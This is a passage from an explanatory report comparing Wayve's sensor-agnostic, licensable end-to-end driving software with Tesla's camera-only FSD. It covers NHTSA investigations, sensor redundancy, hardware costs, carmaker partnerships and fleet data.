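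Fatal crashes are also hard to interpret, because redactions in federal filings limit what the public can learn about what Tesla's systems did. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes in the United States from filings that list either Full Self-Driving or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance product, as switched on.

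NHTSA has several inquiries open, and two concern the driverless cars directly, though neither is a finding of fault. On the day the Cybercab launched, the agency began auditing how Tesla certified a car without conventional controls as meeting federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October it opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three video links, and the notice lists no crashes.

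The inquiries into supervised FSD involve more evidence of harm. One concerns glare, fog and other conditions that degrade the cameras. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to NHTSA (2026). Tesla has since updated the software, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reported that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes linked to the problem. These failures may reflect the limits of Tesla's cameras more than those of end-to-end learning, since a planner cannot avoid a car that the cameras do not pick up.

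Another investigation bears more directly on Kendall's case. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million Teslas, and the agency knew of 58 incidents when it opened the investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025). In some, the car ran a red light, and in others it drove in the wrong direction. Kendall and his co-authors used a car running a red light as their example in 2021 to show why end-to-end systems are hard to diagnose. Tesla's engineers now have to explain such failures to a regulator without the design that Elluswamy called easier to debug.

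## Why does Kendall want Wayve to work with any sensors and any carmaker?

Kendall agrees with Tesla about end-to-end learning, but not about which sensors a car needs or who should sell the software. Tesla relies on cameras alone and keeps FSD for its own cars. Wayve's software is sensor-agnostic, meaning it can work with different combinations of cameras, radar and lidar, and Kendall wants to license it to any carmaker. The licensing plan depends on that flexibility, because carmakers choose their own sensors and a supplier that insisted on one set would lose customers.

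### Cameras, radar and lidar

Kendall told Sequoia Capital that cameras alone can work for driver assistance and can "get you to human level," but that Wayve wants to do better than people. For eyes-off and driverless operation, he favors cameras and radars all around the car and one lidar at the front. He says the industry outside Tesla has settled on this layout and that the parts cost under $2,000.

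Part of his case is redundancy. Suppose cameras miss a stopped car once in 10,000 encounters and radar misses it once in 100 (both numbers are invented). If the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same car only once in a million encounters. Real sensors do worse, because heavy rain can degrade both at once. But even a mediocre second sensor helps a lot if it fails for different reasons. For example, the low sun that blinds a camera has no effect on radar.

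Kendall also argues that cameras alone can't prevent some crashes. He told Sequoia Capital that human error causes 95% or more of accidents, so an attentive camera-only system could prevent many of them, while radar or lidar would help with some of the rest. That percentage is less reliable than it sounds. An NHTSA survey attributed the last critical failure to the driver in a similar share of crashes, 94%, but the agency warned against reading that as the cause. A crash in which a driver brakes too late in fog may count as human error, for example, even if a camera might have done no better.

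Musk argues that extra sensors make a car less safe. In a post on X in August 2025, he blamed "sensor contention" and asked "which one wins?" when lidar or radar conflicts with the cameras. This is a real problem, because a car that brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle will brake for more real obstacles but also for more false ones, such as a radar reflection from an overhead sign. Braking hard for no reason on a highway can cause a crash.

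End-to-end learning weakens Musk's objection, though, because nobody has to write a rule for which sensor to trust when they disagree. A network trained on both can learn to give radar more weight in fog and cameras more weight under a road sign, if the training data contains enough of these disagreements. When the interviewer raised Tesla's argument, Kendall called it "the wrong debate to be having." He didn't cite a test of the same model with and without radar, which would be the best evidence. But radar might help prevent crashes like the ones in glare and fog that NHTSA is investigating.

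Kendall thinks a lack of intelligence, rather than of sensors, holds back eyes-off driving. In *Tech Unheard Episode 6*, a 2025 podcast from the chip designer Arm, he imagined a person in a car with blacked-out windows who could see only a display of what the car's sensors detect. That person could still drive anywhere, he said. The thought experiment is persuasive for ordinary conditions, but it doesn't cover a camera that fails at speed or has mud on the lens, which is where redundancy matters most.

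He was less sure about the computer. He told Arm that a chip capable of about 200 trillion operations per second is enough for good hands-off supervised driving, but that "the jury's still out" on whether it could support eyes-off driving in general. He expected chips up to five times as powerful to be enough for that. His $2,000 figure appears to cover only the sensors, so the computer would cost extra.

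Kendall has also become more favorable to lidar. In 2022, he listed it with HD maps and hand-written rules as an obstacle to scaling. In September 2025, Nissan revealed a prototype that combined Wayve's software with a next-generation lidar, according to GreenFleet's *Nissan to introduce AI driver assistance tech from Wayve*. Two months later, Sequoia published the interview in which he recommended a front lidar. Wayve's own cars have changed more slowly. The car he used for that interview had only cameras, and *Tech firm Wayve has got the first licence from TfL* describes the London taxis as using cameras and radar.

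His remarks to Arm suggest that he reconciles the two positions by objecting to equipment that a company retrofits to a small number of robotaxis, while accepting whatever carmakers can install at the factory in millions of cars. The distinction is sensible, but it is a change from treating lidar itself as the hurdle. It also suits his business, since Wayve sells to Nissan and would find it hard to call Nissan's use of lidar a mistake.

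### What the hardware costs

Kendall's lowest price is the most likely to mislead. He told Ostrovsky, for the TIME article of April 2026, that the cameras and computer chips built into Wayve's Ford Mustang Mach-E cost a few hundred dollars. Waymo's robotaxis cost tens of thousands, by some industry estimates. But Ostrovsky points out that the Ford's hardware is for supervised driving, and that Wayve would need more sensors to do without a driver.

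| Hardware | Cost | Kind of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and chips in Wayve's Mustang Mach-E | A few hundred dollars, according to Kendall | Supervised |
| Surround cameras, surround radars and one front lidar | Under $2,000, according to Kendall | Eyes-off or driverless, in Kendall's view |
| Waymo's 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars | Tens of thousands of dollars, by some industry estimates (possibly for the whole vehicle) | Driverless, in public service |

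The fairer comparison is between the $2,000 set and Waymo's. But Wayve has no driverless service to show that the cheaper set is enough, and Kendall's figure excludes the cost of the car.

Waymo is also cutting its hardware. Its latest vehicle has 23 sensors, the number given in the table, which is 42% fewer than the previous generation's total of about 40. Ostrovsky thinks this cut weakens Wayve's claim to a cost advantage.

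The cost of sensors matters less to a taxi operator than to a carmaker. If a robotaxi carried $20,000 of extra equipment and lasted 200,000 miles, the equipment would add 10 cents a mile, far less than a driver's wages. A private buyer would pay the $20,000 up front for a car that spends most of the day parked. Kendall therefore needs cheap hardware to get Wayve's system into private cars, while Waymo can run a taxi service with expensive sensors.

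### One model for many cars

Wayve doesn't train a new driving model from scratch for each customer. From Kendall's accounts to Sequoia Capital and Arm, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Wayve trains a large base model on data from many countries, vehicles and sensor sets, from simple dashcams to cars with lidar. By 2025, the collection had passed 100 petabytes, or 100 million gigabytes.
2. Engineers specialize the model for one customer's sensors and onboard chip. They have to make it efficient enough to run in real time.
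3. They adjust the driving style to suit the brand. Kendall said Wayve can tell from human driving data where helpful assertiveness turns into aggression.

Kendall told Sequoia Capital that the base model takes more than 99% of the cost, time and effort. Suppose a complete model for one customer costs 1 unit, with 0.99 for the base and 0.01 for the adaptation. Serving ten customers with a shared base model would then cost 0.99 + (10 × 0.01) = 1.09 units, while building ten separate models would cost 10 units. An eleventh customer would add only 0.01 units to the shared cost, which is why Kendall wants as many carmakers as possible.

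That sum leaves out the cost of proving each vehicle safe, which depends on its brakes, sensor positions and computer as well as the driving model. If this validation costs 0.2 units per vehicle, serving ten customers would cost 3.09 units with a shared base and 12 without one. Sharing would then cut the total cost by a factor of about four instead of nine.

The 0.2 is a guess, but Kendall told Arm that evaluating these systems and proving their safety is among the harder problems. In the same interview he used 99% for a different split, saying that the learning algorithms were less than 1% of the work and the infrastructure around them was the rest. He probably means "nearly all" in both cases and isn't quoting a figure from Wayve's accounts.

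Adapting the software does seem quick. Journalists tried a Nissan with Wayve's software in Tokyo in September 2025, four months after Wayve first drove in the city or got the vehicle. In Stellantis' announcement of its own partnership with Wayve, Kendall said that a prototype took less than two months. Putting the software into production cars is harder, however. Nissan's first may come as late as March 2028, about two and a half years after the Tokyo demonstration.

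Sharing a base model also spreads its faults. If the model misjudges rail crossings, several brands could have the same problem at once, and Wayve would have to fix the model and retest it on every type of car.

### The market Kendall is after

Kendall's commercial argument is mostly about the size of the market. He told Sequoia Capital that the world builds 90 million cars a year and that Tesla builds a couple of million, or roughly 2%. Companies that could use an outside supplier build most of the rest. In February 2026, when Wayve announced $1.5 billion of new funding, he said that autonomy "will not scale through city-by-city robotaxi deployments alone," according to Autonomous Vehicle International. He also told Ostrovsky that by the 2030s there would be almost no demand for a new car without hands-off and eyes-off driving.

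Wayve's market is at most the other 88 million cars, and today it is much smaller. Kendall said in a Bloomberg interview, quoted in PYMNTS's *Wayve Reportedly Ready to Roll Out Self-Driving Tech*, that carmakers were building "millions of units" with the necessary hardware. He told Arm that many high-end vehicles had it and that the mass market was a couple of years behind. Some carmakers will also write their own software or buy it from one of Wayve's competitors.

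Wayve's potential revenue is also smaller than total car sales suggest. Ostrovsky puts those sales at roughly $2 trillion, ten times the taxi market in which Waymo competes. That is about $22,000 a car, of which a software supplier would get only a license fee.

### Contracts, plans and rides

Wayve has announced production agreements with Nissan and Mercedes-Benz, but its other arrangements range from a running service to a non-binding memorandum.

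| Partner | Status | Timing | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | Definitive agreements, December 2025 | First car in Japan by March 2028 | Driver watches the road |
| Mercedes-Benz | Definitive production agreement, September 2026 | Integration within two years | Driver watches the road |
| Stellantis | Technology partnership, May 2026 | Planned for North America in 2028 | Driver watches the road |
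| Uber, in London | Public rides in a one-year trial | Began September 2026 | Licensed driver on board |
| Nissan and Uber, in Tokyo | Planned pilot | Target of late 2026 | Safety driver on board |
| Stellantis and Uber | Non-binding memorandum, June 2026 | No launch date | None; the aim is driverless operation |

*Nissan, Wayve agree to co-develop AI-based Pro-Pilot* (Youd, 2025) reports that Nissan will put Wayve's software in the next version of its driver-assistance system, ProPilot, across a broad range of models. An AFP story in The Peninsula (2025) called the agreement Wayve's first deal to supply a carmaker on a mass scale.

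The Mercedes agreement is vaguer. Lambert (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, notes that the announcement names no models and no level of automation. Popa (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*, explains that the driver remains responsible because the system only promises assistance on city streets and highways. Mercedes had already gone further on motorways with its own Drive Pilot system. In December 2024, Germany's motor transport authority cleared it for eyes-off driving at up to 95 kilometers per hour, but only in the right-hand lane, behind another vehicle and above 4°C. Wayve's product will cover many more roads, but the driver will have to keep watching on all of them.

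Stellantis, the owner of Jeep, Fiat and Peugeot, says it "plans to integrate" Wayve's software into its driver-assistance platform. The two companies call the result "Level 2++," a marketing term for supervised driving that is hands-free in town as well as on the highway. Their robotaxi project with Uber is much less certain. WebWire's *Stellantis, Wayve, and Uber Partner to Scale Robotaxis Globally* describes the three companies' memorandum as a framework for future agreements and says each company remains free to work with others.

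According to Wayve, Uber may match anyone who orders an UberX in London with a Wayve car at no extra cost, and the rider can switch to a conventional car before the Wayve car arrives. Wayve needs further approval from the British government to remove the onboard driver. Platinum Media Group (2026) gives late 2026 as the target for the Tokyo pilot.

All three carmakers also invested in Wayve's February 2026 funding round, according to Wayve, so they have a financial interest in its success. Their orders are still evidence in favor of Wayve's system, because a carmaker that installed a bad system would risk far more than its investment in Wayve.

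### Tesla's larger fleet

Tesla has over six million vehicles collecting data for FSD, according to Ostrovsky, while carmakers have not yet started selling cars with Wayve's software. The gap matters most for rare events. An event that happens once every 10 million miles would happen at least 100 times a year to Tesla's customers, who drive well over a billion miles a year with FSD. Wayve's cars would have had about a 9% chance of encountering it even once on their 500-city tour.

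Kendall thinks diversity is what makes data useful. He told Sequoia Capital that Wayve gathers recordings from dashcams, fleets, carmakers and robot operators, then uses software to find unusual scenes and situations that its model handles badly. This narrows the gap with Tesla, since millions of miles of uneventful commuting improve a model very little. Wayve also collects radar and lidar readings, which Tesla's camera-only cars can't supply.

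But Tesla can also search for unusual scenes, and it has many more recordings to search. Its cars have similar cameras in similar positions, so a recording from one is easy to use for another. Wayve has to learn from many camera heights, angles and resolutions. That variety probably helps its model adapt to a new car, but it makes each recording a less exact match for any one customer's vehicle.

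Wayve's agreements with carmakers could eventually bring in far more data. Kendall told Ostrovsky that each deployment gives the system more experience, which improves it and opens up further uses, a cycle he calls a flywheel. The same cycle would help his competitors, and Tesla's is already under way.

### Rival suppliers and slow customers

Waymo could also supply carmakers. In April 2025, it reached a preliminary agreement with Toyota and was considering personally owned cars as well as taxis, according to Ostrovsky. Waymo would bring a long driverless record to that market, but it would have to cut the cost of its hardware to what a car buyer would pay.

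A supplier can expect little exclusivity from a carmaker such as Mercedes. Lambert counts three self-driving systems at the company, and Nvidia is working with Mercedes on an S-Class that is ready for driverless operation. Nvidia has also invested in Wayve and supplies the hardware on which Wayve trains its model, so Wayve is competing with one of its own backers for Mercedes's business. Using several suppliers is prudent for Mercedes, but Wayve can't count on winning the company's whole range. Software that a carmaker can add without redesigning the car may also be easier to replace.

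Carmakers also control the pace. In 2025, Kendall told Bloomberg that Wayve would launch with global carmakers in the United States and Germany "in the near term," according to an excerpt in Human Progress' *SoftBank-Backed Self-Driving Firm Wayve Nears Commercial Debut*. He didn't name them or give a date. By February 2026, Wayve was promising the first consumer cars from 2027, and Stellantis planned its first North American model with Wayve for 2028. Tesla, by contrast, could send FSD version 12 to cars its customers already owned.

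Kendall argues that the wait is worthwhile because factory-built cars will be cheaper and easier to certify around the world than cars Wayve retrofits itself. He told Sequoia Capital that this was the way to get "tens and hundreds of thousands of robo-taxis" on the road at an affordable price. London's transport authority has so far approved up to 15 robo-taxis.
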